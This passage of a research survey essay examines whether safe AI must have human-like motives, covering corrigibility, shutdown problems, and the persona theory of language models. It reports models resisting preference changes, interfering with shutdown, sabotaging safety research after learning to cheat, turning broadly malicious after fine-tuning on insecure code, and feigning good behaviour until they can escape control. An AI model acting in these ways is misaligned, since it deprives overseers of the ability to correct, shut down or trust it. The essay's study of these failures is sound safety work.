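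Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded in a LinkedIn post that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years. LeCun wants engineers to build AI systems that can only act to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, alongside many simpler rules such as not running people over. He compared these built-in objectives to the instincts that evolution gave animals. So LeCun accepts that an AI needs something that functions as a drive. But he keeps the submission that Hinton thinks will fail, and his plan depends on engineers being able to write the objectives into the system's design. That would avoid the difficulty of instilling motives by training, but only if someone can define empathy precisely enough to write it down.

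Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image database, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference. She said he had framed the matter wrongly and called for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if Hinton's plan works. Children cannot overrule their mothers on the most important things, and people who depended on their machines' instincts would be in much the same position, with no prospect of growing out of it.

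## The case that safe AI need not be human-like

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the most developed answer to the argument from goals in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. He accepts much of what Yudkowsky and Soares say, including that value is fragile, and he thinks current methods may well produce AIs with strange motives. But he thinks this is a problem for an AI that rules, and that developers should instead try to build one that follows instructions safely.

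He uses "human-like motivations" to mean motives built from human concepts, whether or not any human has those motives. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would count if its concept of a paperclip matched ours. His question is narrower than Hinton's or Byrnes's. He asks whether an AI must share, say, our concept of honesty to be safely honest, not whether it needs love or pride.

Following instructions safely, in his sense, is roughly the same as being corrigible. An AI needs to be corrigible only on the tasks people give it, at its actual level of ability, not on every conceivable input.

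### What would make an AI go rogue

Carlsmith set out a framework for this question in February 2025. He treats going rogue as a choice between an AI's best rogue option and its best alternative, and names four parts of the AI's motivation that affect the choice. *Satisfaction* is how good the alternative looks to the AI. *Ambition* is how much it wants the power that success would bring. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and *failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

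His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the money and the new life at 100, the lying and stealing at −40, failure at −80, and her present job at 20. The theft is then worth half of 60 minus half of 80, or −10, which is less than 20, so she stays in her job. If she were certain to succeed, the theft would be worth 60 and she would do it.

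An AI that could take over the world easily, by many different methods, would be in a more extreme version of the second position. It would not have to fear failure and could choose a method it had no objection to, so almost any ambition would be enough to motivate a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it could always satisfy slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that such a preference gives the AI some reason to take over, but that whether it does also depends on the other three parts of its motivation and on its options. Societies similarly limit crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

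This is a good reply for AIs that people can still stop. It is much weaker for a superintelligence that risks nothing by failing, because then its safety depends almost entirely on inhibition.

### Making money without breaking the law

Developers can limit an AI's ambition by building it to care only about short-term results. Carlsmith thinks such AIs could be very useful, for instance in watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour, and he sees no strong commercial demand for a machine that optimizes the whole future. But people will want some AIs to pursue results over years, and those AIs will have some reason to gather power. In his example, an owner tells an agent to make lots of money without breaking the law. The agent must be motivated to obey the law as well as to make money.

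An AI could care about obeying the law in two ways. If it cares about an outcome, such as minimizing crime, it will commit a crime today to prevent five later. If it cares about its own actions, it will reject any action that breaks the law, even if refusing today will lead it to commit five crimes later. Carlsmith, who uses lying as his example, calls this second kind of motive non-consequentialist. He wants AIs to follow instructions in the same way, by checking whether each action follows them rather than trying to maximize obedience over time.

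Suppose an owner gives an agent ten years to make money, then decides in the third year to shut it down. An agent that cared about ten years of profit would have a reason to prevent this. So would one that wanted to obey as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, since it cannot obey any once it is off. An agent that only follows its current instructions will let the owner switch it off. Carlsmith compares this last agent to a virtuous person who works hard to save children because virtue requires it, not out of concern for the children. We might think less of such a person, but he suggests that the same detachment could be desirable in an AI.

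The restriction also needs the right weight. Suppose the agent counts each dollar of profit as one point and each crime as minus 10 million. It will turn down a crime that earns $1 million but commit one that earns $50 million. An infinite penalty would prevent this, but then no profit could make up for even a one-in-a-billion chance that a contract was illegal, so the agent would never sign one. Carlsmith's best guess is that weights should be finite. Developers would then have to find a weight large enough to prevent profitable crimes without stopping the agent from doing its work.

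### The analogy with image classifiers

Programs that recognize cats in photographs do not see as people do, and researchers can make them misclassify a picture by altering it in ways that would not mislead a person. Yet such programs are often reliable on new photographs, including some quite unlike those in their training. Carlsmith compares picking a picture of a cat from a set of pictures to picking an action that fits a common-sense reading of some instructions from a set of actions. He thinks that if a program can learn to do the first well enough by inhuman means, an AI could plausibly do the same with the second. He assumes that the training examples are accurate and that the AI is not deceiving its trainers.

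He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference would matter only if it arose in an important situation and made the result dangerous, not merely odd. Human concepts vary too. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched act is honest, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not conclude that Bob would lie in it.

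Value fragility doesn't carry over directly to corrigibility, because recognizing a cat is easier than making the most cat-like thing possible. A slightly wrong concept can still sort most cases correctly, while a search for its most extreme example is likely to produce something strange. Carlsmith thinks honesty usually works as a filter. An honest person makes sure an action is honest enough, then decides on other grounds. Even an AI that always chose the most "schmonest" action, judged by a slightly wrong concept of honesty, would not obviously need to take over the world to do it, whereas power is useful for almost any long-term outcome. He says nobody has yet made a good case for the *fragility of corrigibility*, the claim that slightly wrong criteria for rejecting rogue actions would probably lead to catastrophe.

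The analogy has a weakness, because most photographs are not attempts to fool a classifier, while an agent trying to make money is in effect searching for actions that its filter will allow. Some of the most profitable will be crimes that the filter fails to recognize. Researchers find pictures that fool classifiers by a similar search. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that small errors are bad when a constraint has to hold back a separate drive for results. But he notes that if the agent seeks profit only because it has been told to, a defect in its instruction-following might also make it worse at seeking profit, which would be a much safer way to fail. This would not help if the agent understood the order to make money perfectly but understood the limits on it poorly.

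### Ways around a prohibition

Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem. If the owner forbids one bad strategy, the agent may find a similar one that the prohibition does not cover. An agent that will not break the law might get the law changed, or build a second agent that is willing to break it. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real difficulty but points out that human-like scruples would not remove it. Perfect values would not stop an AI from taking over. Perfect scruples would not stop it either if it had enough routes to power, because it would choose one that its scruples allowed. If the objection succeeds, it counts against Sarma and Hay's proposal as much as against Carlsmith's.

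Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is more fundamental. Their main argument is that solving hard problems largely means getting around obstacles, so the kind of thinking that finds a clever solution will also find a way past the programmers' restrictions. They call corrigibility "anti-natural" for this reason, and expect that training for it will produce only another brittle proxy. The argument appears in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a selection from their book's online supplement published in September 2025, before Carlsmith's essay.

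Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a shutdown button. Suppose an AI scores outcomes by one rule until someone presses the button, and afterwards by another rule that rewards shutting down cleanly. If it expects 10 points from carrying on and 4 from shutting down, it will try to stop people from pressing the button. Its programmers could raise the shutdown score to 10 to make it indifferent. But if the work then goes badly and it expects only 6 points from carrying on, it has a reason to frighten someone into pressing the button. MIRI held workshops on problems like this with mathematicians, one of them an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a good solution. They add that the world has put very little effort into finding one.

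Carlsmith thinks this work has focused too much on agents that maximize a single, unchanging score. One reason people expect advanced AIs to be like this is the *money pump* argument. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but poorer. He answers that an agent can rank its options consistently at every moment and still follow a rule about what it does at that moment. He also doubts that the occasional bad trade would matter much, since he thinks people who want to succeed usually gain more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences perfectly coherent.

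Carlsmith does accept a plainer version of the worry. An agent that cannot break the law will generally make less money than one that can, so anything that pushes it to make more money also pushes against the rule. A commenter on his essay argues that this pressure would overcome the rule. The commenter thinks people keep to norms largely because they care about what kind of person they are, and that AIs trained for results would adopt the rules only superficially. This is close to what Byrnes says about pride and approval. If the commenter is right, Carlsmith's rule-following AI might need a human-like drive after all.

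Experiments have not settled whether capable AIs tend to resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed. A comment beneath *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cites later work in which about equally capable models did not behave this way, which suggests that something other than intelligence was responsible. In tests by Palisade Research, models interfered with a shutdown mechanism. The researcher Neel Nanda concluded that they were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do, but a Palisade employee replied that some still interfered after explicit instructions about which order took priority. These tests were artificial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it.

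### Unfamiliar situations

Carlsmith grants that strange motives make an AI harder to predict. If we knew a program recognized cats exactly as people do, we would be more confident about how it would handle a new picture. Predictability matters most the first time an AI has a real opportunity to seize power, because people cannot safely test that situation in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. People could first make him the mock dictator of a town, but he would know the townspeople could still beat him up, so they would learn little from the trial about what he would do with an army.

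They also argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to reduce this difference. They could increase an AI's abilities only when it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work. If the AI could not tell which cases were in the sample, it could not distinguish the dangerous cases from the ones people were checking.

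None of this works if the AI behaves well in tests to get its freedom. Carlsmith is very worried about that and thinks alien motives are one possible cause. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no model that had reasoned that it was alien to people, preferred a world they would find worthless, and should therefore deceive them. The misbehaviour he had seen mostly served recognizable goals, such as completing a task. Another reader answered that good behaviour so far proves little, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well until it could escape control.

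Carlsmith calls the prospect of relying on alien AI "extremely scary" and says we should try very hard not to bet on it. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, about as obedient as the chatbots of 2025, will help researchers find a better way to build more powerful ones.

### Where likeness may be needed

Carlsmith thinks safe AI may have to be quite human-like in one respect. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), he argues that AIs will have to apply our concepts to situations no one has faced before, and that they should do so in a way we would endorse on reflection. He says "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no correct way to do it. For example, people who start from the same moral practices could reach different conclusions about medical experiments on pigs, and we may care about reaching a conclusion by our own way of thinking even if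 nothing makes that way uniquely right.

Most dangerous behaviour does not raise this problem, because it takes no subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. Manipulation is his main exception. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric may or may not be, and an AI that could predict exactly how each person would respond to each wording would face hard cases all the time. It often could not ask us what to do, because the case might be too complicated to explain or there might not be time. Or it might know that we would say yes to one wording and no to another, so choosing the wording would itself raise the question of manipulation.

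Carlsmith expects a superintelligence to know how people would extend the concept of manipulation to new cases, and he is more concerned about whether it would act on that knowledge. He would like to leave the subtlest philosophical questions until safe AIs can help with them, but those AIs would already be in a position to manipulate us. So they may need both a very human-like concept of manipulation and a disposition to extend it as we would. If so, he says, alien motives are a serious problem here. This requires human-like concepts and, in part, a human-like way of thinking, but not human emotions, drives or experience.

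It is still a large exception, since manipulation can come up in almost any conversation where an AI gives advice. A commenter adds that people disagree so much about philosophy that many of their ways of doing it must be wrong, so an AI would have to either adopt one tradition and impose it on everyone else or somehow combine them all. Carlsmith thinks the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow is much like the question of whose goals it should serve, and does not try to answer it.

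### Machines with no purposes of their own

Some researchers go further and want AI to be unlike people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which it should be uncertain about at first and learn about from human behaviour. Such a machine would have no purposes of its own, so if it learned that its owner liked coffee, it would bring some without wanting coffee itself.

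The uncertainty is meant to make the machine accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, analyses this idea. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner allows good plans and stops bad ones, the result is worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 otherwise, or 6 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

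This reason weakens as the robot learns. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, and it knows that its owner mistakenly stops one good plan in 20. Going ahead is worth 9.8, and letting the owner decide is worth about 9.4, so the robot does better by ignoring the switch. For this reason, Carlsmith objects to relying on uncertainty. He adds that an uncertain AI might look for answers in ways that people would not accept, such as scanning their brains. If the robot had learned what people want, ignoring the switch might do no harm. But if it was confidently wrong, people could no longer use the switch to correct it.

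Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, would avoid building an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The system would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that someone wrote it, not as something to imitate. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

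Human-like motives would be a defect in a system like Scientist AI. Bengio has compared today's AI agents to actors who imitate people and try to please them, and Scientist AI to a psychologist who can understand and predict bad behaviour without sharing the motives behind it. Scientist AI would still need to understand people very well, so it might well have human-like concepts.

An obvious objection is that people want AIs that do things. A program could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal and then carry out the answer, and the two together would be an agent. Bengio and colleagues also propose using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This is similar to Carlsmith's filter, but it sits outside the agent, where the agent's goals are less likely to corrupt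 it. A capable agent might still look for harmful actions that the guardrail rates as safe.

### AI that does not seem to be a person

In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which would show all the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it felt anything. He thought developers could build it within two or three years by combining fluent conversation, an empathetic personality, a long memory, claims to have experiences and the ability to pursue goals. He expected many people would then believe their AIs were conscious and campaign for AI rights, welfare and even citizenship.

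Suleyman advises leaving these features out on purpose. He wants AI companions that always present themselves as AIs and do not claim to feel shame, jealousy or a desire to be free. He objects specifically to behaviour that suggests human-like experience. His advice is compatible with Carlsmith's view, since an AI could understand human honesty exactly and never speak as if it had feelings. It fits less well with Minai's hope that people and machines will understand each other because they are alike, or with Hinton's proposal, since a machine with maternal instincts would be hard to present as a mere tool.

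Changing how an AI talks about itself would not necessarily change its motives. A model trained never to mention a wish to keep running might still act to avoid shutdown, and people would have lost one possible warning. Training a model either to deny or to claim feelings would also make its statements about them worthless as evidence.

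## The case that language models are human-like by default

Suleyman's advice depends on developers being able to choose whether an AI seems like a person. Marks and colleagues doubt that they can. Anthropic does train Claude to be warm and conversational, but Marks and colleagues say human-like behaviour is the default, and that they would not know how to train an assistant without it. They explain this with the persona selection model, which they published in February 2026. If they are right, anyone who builds an AI from human text gets some kind of human-likeness whether or not they want it, and has to ask which kind it is and whether it makes the AI safer.

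### Characters in predicted text

The theory starts from the premise that a network has to model characters to continue their stories. In one example from Marks and colleagues, the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. In the model's completion, David writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues use the term *personas* for the characters a network learns to simulate, which include real people, invented people and fictional machines.

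They do not claim the idea is new. The computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed in 2022 that a language model is a model of the agent that produced its text. That year the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators that can run many characters without being any of them, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested thinking of chatbot conversation as role play. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that developers had asked models to play a helpful AI assistant when hardly any existing text described one, which left the models to fill in much of the character.

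The persona selection model also describes post-training. When a base model receives a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", it has to predict what sort of character the Assistant is, and in effect it assigns a probability to each of many possible characters. Each training example is evidence that raises the probability of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the rest.

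Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer, 9% to it being careless and 1% to it being malicious. A careful programmer leaves a security hole in one program in 1,000, a careless one in one in 10, and a malicious one in half. After one insecure program, the probabilities are about 6% careful, 60% careless and 34% malicious. After a second, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is about 74%, up from 1% at the start.

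The theory is about the Assistant, not the network that simulates it. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to a network, but that it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's, as people discuss Hamlet's. They also accept that post-training can teach new skills, and that the Assistant's character may vary with the conversation. For instance, a long prompt filled with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests gives the network strong evidence that this Assistant agrees to them.

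### Emergent misalignment

A 2025 result from Jan Betley and colleagues persuaded many people. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with replies that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and talked of harming people or taking over the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to the persona theory, the insecure code was evidence that the Assistant was malicious, subversive or sarcastic, and a character like that behaves badly elsewhere too.

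A control supports this reading. When users openly request insecure code, training on the same code does not make the model broadly hostile. Someone who writes insecure code on request is following instructions, so the examples are not evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play. Anthropic saw the same pattern after training Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The model went on to sabotage safety research, but not if it had been told to cheat during training.

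Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, and training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and had no examples to copy. A score carries very little information about how a villain behaves, so this suggests that the training drew on something already in the network.

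One reader of the post on the persona theory objected that its defenders could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are well-meaning amateurs, so the theory would also have seemed to fit if GPT-4o had stayed friendly. One of the authors replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness. The model fills in only a few lines each time, and those lines always contain a security hole. In the invented numbers above, a run of these holes soon outweighs the fact that careless programmers are much more common than malicious ones. But the theory is only a rough description, because it implies that a model would almost certainly be malicious after 6,000 insecure answers, whereas the real models are malicious only some of the time. The reader was also right that predictions made in advance would be better evidence.

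### Characters inside the network

If post-training selects a character, traces of that character should exist in the network beforehand. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many patterns, called features, which people can often interpret. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad training, and tested the effect of amplifying each one. The feature with the most control over misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

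The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's behaviour did not change until bad examples made up a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code. Training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. This result is easier to explain if the earlier training had changed which character was active than if the model had learned malice from scratch.

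Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Amplifying a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination. But a villainous theme was not enough to cause the effect, which also depended on the structure of the replies or on phrasing typical of AI-written text.

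Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a simpler method, which the company tried on two small open models. Researchers record a network's activity when it is acting out a trait, such as evil, flattery or making things up, and subtract its activity when it is not. Adding the difference to the model's activity makes it show the trait. Training on wrong answers to maths problems increased all three traits. But adding the "evil" pattern during training protected the models, because the pattern already supplied the change that training would otherwise have made. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine.

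Two later studies looked at when such patterns form. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns from an early stage of pre-training still steer the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that emotional content is as easy to detect in the activity of base models as in the activity of post-trained models. Both results fit the claim that post-training selects and adjusts what pre-training has already produced.

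The most direct evidence about the Assistant comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had three open models play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each. In all three models, the largest difference between the roles' internal patterns ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The Assistant was at the far professional end. When the researchers pushed base models toward that end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of therapists and consultants. The Assistant therefore seems to be made largely from helpful human professionals, and to acquire the idea of being an AI later.

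A model does not always keep the Assistant character. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, and the models stayed close to the character when helping with coding and writing but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Llama 3.3 70B came to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far the models' internal activity could move from its usual range cut harmful replies to one kind of jailbreak by nearly 60%, with no loss of ability on four standard tests. The drift fits the theory's picture of a character picked from a wider range. A developer who gets a human-like character by default therefore cannot count on keeping it for a whole conversation.

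### Could the theory be wrong?

Marks and colleagues list several mistakes by assistants that do not look human. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that this was correct, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of gibberish can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

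Proponents explain miscounted letters, self-contradiction and gibberish as the network simulating a character badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may believe it too, but is still writing a character. They compare self-contradiction to an actor following inconsistent directions, and gibberish to getting an author drunk. This is reasonable for miscounted letters, but if every inhuman act can count as bad acting, no behaviour could refute the theory. To be testable, it has to make predictions that could fail, for example about what a base model already contains or how a character's traits should fit together.

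Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a prediction of the first kind. Amram instructed a small post-trained model, Olmo 3 7B, to harbour a secret wish to harm the user but to behave well because it had no opportunity to do harm, then had it answer 300 everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. After removing any answer that looked harmful or unusual, Amram had the base model estimate how likely the rest were under two descriptions of the assistant, one with the secret wish and one without. Given two batches of 30 answers, one of them from the secretly hostile model, this method picked out the hostile batch about 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when Amram simply asked it, and the model that wrote the answers did worse than chance.

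The result is hard to explain unless the base model already had a detailed idea of how a secretly hostile assistant would write. The experiment doesn't quite test post-training, since the hostile intention came from an instruction. The method also failed on sequences of numbers, where it could not tell a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish to befriend them.

The evidence is weaker for the prediction that a model's traits will be consistent with each other. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model separately on six kinds of bad material, then asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, or bad security or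 legal advice, chose the aligned description every time, although they too behaved harmfully. Given ten tries at each question, the insecure-code version gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, and the other two did so for over 90%.

Defenders might reply that malicious people often claim to be good, but the theory would then fit either result. Weckauff and colleagues point out that the theory also leaves open how coherent the new character should be. They found signs that the network encodes harmful behaviour and self-description separately, so that training can change one without the other. If so, training selects something closer to a loose set of traits than to a whole person.

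Bad training may also damage the network's ability to play characters. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models trained on harmful data gave more extreme and less consistent answers when filling in questionnaires in character. In one large model, the internal differences between characters also became simpler. This could happen alongside selection, but some of the villainous behaviour would then come from the damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that two rival accounts involve no persona, and criticizes one persona account for relying on correlations. The experiments in which researchers amplified or suppressed a feature are stronger evidence, because doing so changed the behaviour directly.

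### How human is the default?

The largest test of whether models behave like people had mixed results. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how well models predicted each person's responses. Base models predicted responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the kind of post-training, but it has grown. For instruction-following versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved its predictions.

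This does not refute the persona theory, because a human-like character, whether Hamlet or a patient, knowledgeable Assistant, need not answer like the average participant in an experiment. But it narrows what "human-like by default" can mean. Base models show the most human-like behaviour, and the training that turns them into assistants removes some of the likeness. The resulting assistant is still a character that people could have written, with recognizably human concepts and apparent motives.

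Even that may overstate the resemblance. One reader of the post bet that a model trained on an alien civilization's text would have more in common with our models than our models have with us. Both models would write a whole program without tiring or getting bored, and start each session with no memory of the last. Another reader replied that a model trained on Klingon text could not predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma. The two readers seem to be comparing different traits, since a model's concepts and moral judgements depend heavily on the text it is trained on, while its memory and stamina depend on how it is built.

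### The mask and the simulator

Even if the Assistant is a human-like character, something else in the network might also have goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme is the *masked shoggoth*, named after a tentacled monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals.

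In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism might choose which character speaks, and this could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, a search for dishonesty in the characters would find nothing, because Bob doesn't know what happened.

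Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and the sides swapped, Claude generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model gave each side about 50%.

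This rules out the idea that a post-trained network only predicts text, because it was completing the user's words and the result of a real coin flip would not depend on the task. The test does not show where the preference comes from. The network might have adopted the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits might affect everything it writes. Other evidence counts against a strong version of the mask view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. An alien agent with steady goals would presumably show some sign of them outside the chat format too.

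Longer reinforcement learning could make language models less human-like. Programs that started from random settings and saw no human games have reached superhuman skill at chess and Go, so this kind of training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a human-like character. Marks and colleagues think this has not happened to language models so far because adapting an existing character is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch, much as evolution turned the same forelimb into wings and flippers. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and the theory did not obviously become worse at predicting behaviour, but Marks and colleagues accept that this may not last.

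There is already some sign of a drawback. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers perform more steadily whatever persona a prompt gives them, but can play that persona less faithfully. The scenario *AI 2027* describes a more serious change, in which training to complete long tasks gradually changes the Assistant's character until it resembles nobody in the original training text. The network would still have only one agent, but people could no longer understand it by reasoning about it as they would about a person.

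### Recognizable faults and a character on paper

If the persona theory holds, it partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AIs will develop strange drives. Training may pick up whatever mechanism is easiest to find, but for a language model that may well be a character it can already simulate. Dangerous behaviour would then come from familiar human traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, and researchers could search the network for patterns they had already found in human stories.

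Familiar faults can still be dangerous, and some of the characters a model can play are not people. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private line of reasoning for Claude Opus 4 about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips. They think training is extremely unlikely to have rewarded this. The paperclip maker is a stock example in writing about AI risk, so the model was apparently drawing on human fears about AI, which are part of the text its default behavior comes from.

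The theory also suggests that Suleyman's advice could backfire. If developers train an otherwise warm assistant to deny having feelings, the network may infer that the Assistant has feelings and hides them, and is therefore dishonest. An Assistant that regards itself as mistreated might come to resent its developers and sabotage their work. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. They report no experiment that tests these predictions.

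They also want developers to provide better role models than HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Some teams have begun adding stories of well-behaved AI to training text, though *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that post-training was still necessary to turn the values into behaviour. In a related effort, Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude. The document is written mainly for Claude and plays a large part in its training. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because Anthropic expects Claude to reason in human concepts and thinks some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging.

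Amanda Askell, who wrote most of Claude's constitution, says in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that people should teach models to be good the way they teach each other. She explains Claude's habits by its training, as one might explain a person's habits by their childhood, and has often worried that it will turn into a troublesome teenager. She wants it to respond readily to human oversight for now, and to have the judgement of a wise and ethical person.

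Those two aims may conflict, because wise and ethical people do not usually let others rewrite their values. Marks and colleagues list traits they want in an AI that seldom appear in fiction, including comfort with being switched off or modified and the ability to cooperate with many copies of oneself. Human text contains few examples of such characters, so developers would have to write them. The persona theory therefore helps least with the trait that matters most to Carlsmith's plan, a willingness to accept correction.

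## Evidence on whether human-likeness makes AI better aligned

If human-likeness makes an AI safer, the more human-like of two otherwise similar systems should behave better. Researchers have compared systems this way, mostly using small systems and artificial tasks. The most careful experiments concern concepts, because psychologists already had a way to measure whether two minds group things alike. Researchers have done fewer experiments on motives, which Hinton, Byrnes and Carlsmith mainly disagree about.

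### Comparing a machine's concepts with ours

To measure representational alignment, researchers first ask people how similar each pair of items in a set is and record the answers in a grid called a similarity matrix, with a row and a column for every item. They then make a second grid from the model, usually by comparing the lists of numbers with which its network encodes each item. Representational alignment is the correlation between the two grids, calculated using only the entries above the diagonal, because the entries below repeat them and the diagonal compares each item with itself.

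Suppose, with invented numbers, that the items are photographs of a dog, a lizard, a fern and a lime. Four items make six pairs.

| Pair | People's score | People's rank | Model's score | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and lizard | 60 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| Fern and lime | 50 | 2 | 70 | 2 |
| Lizard and fern | 20 | 3 | 80 | 1 |
| Lizard and lime | 15 | 4 | 60 | 3 |
| Dog and fern | 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
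| Dog and lime | 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

People group the animals together and the plants together, while the model groups the green things together. The usual measure, Spearman's correlation, compares only how the pairs rank. The differences in rank are 3, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to *S* = 14. For *n* pairs, the correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 84/210, or 0.6. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. If further training raised the model's score for the dog and the lizard to 90 and changed nothing else, the correlation would rise to about 0.94.

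### Vision models

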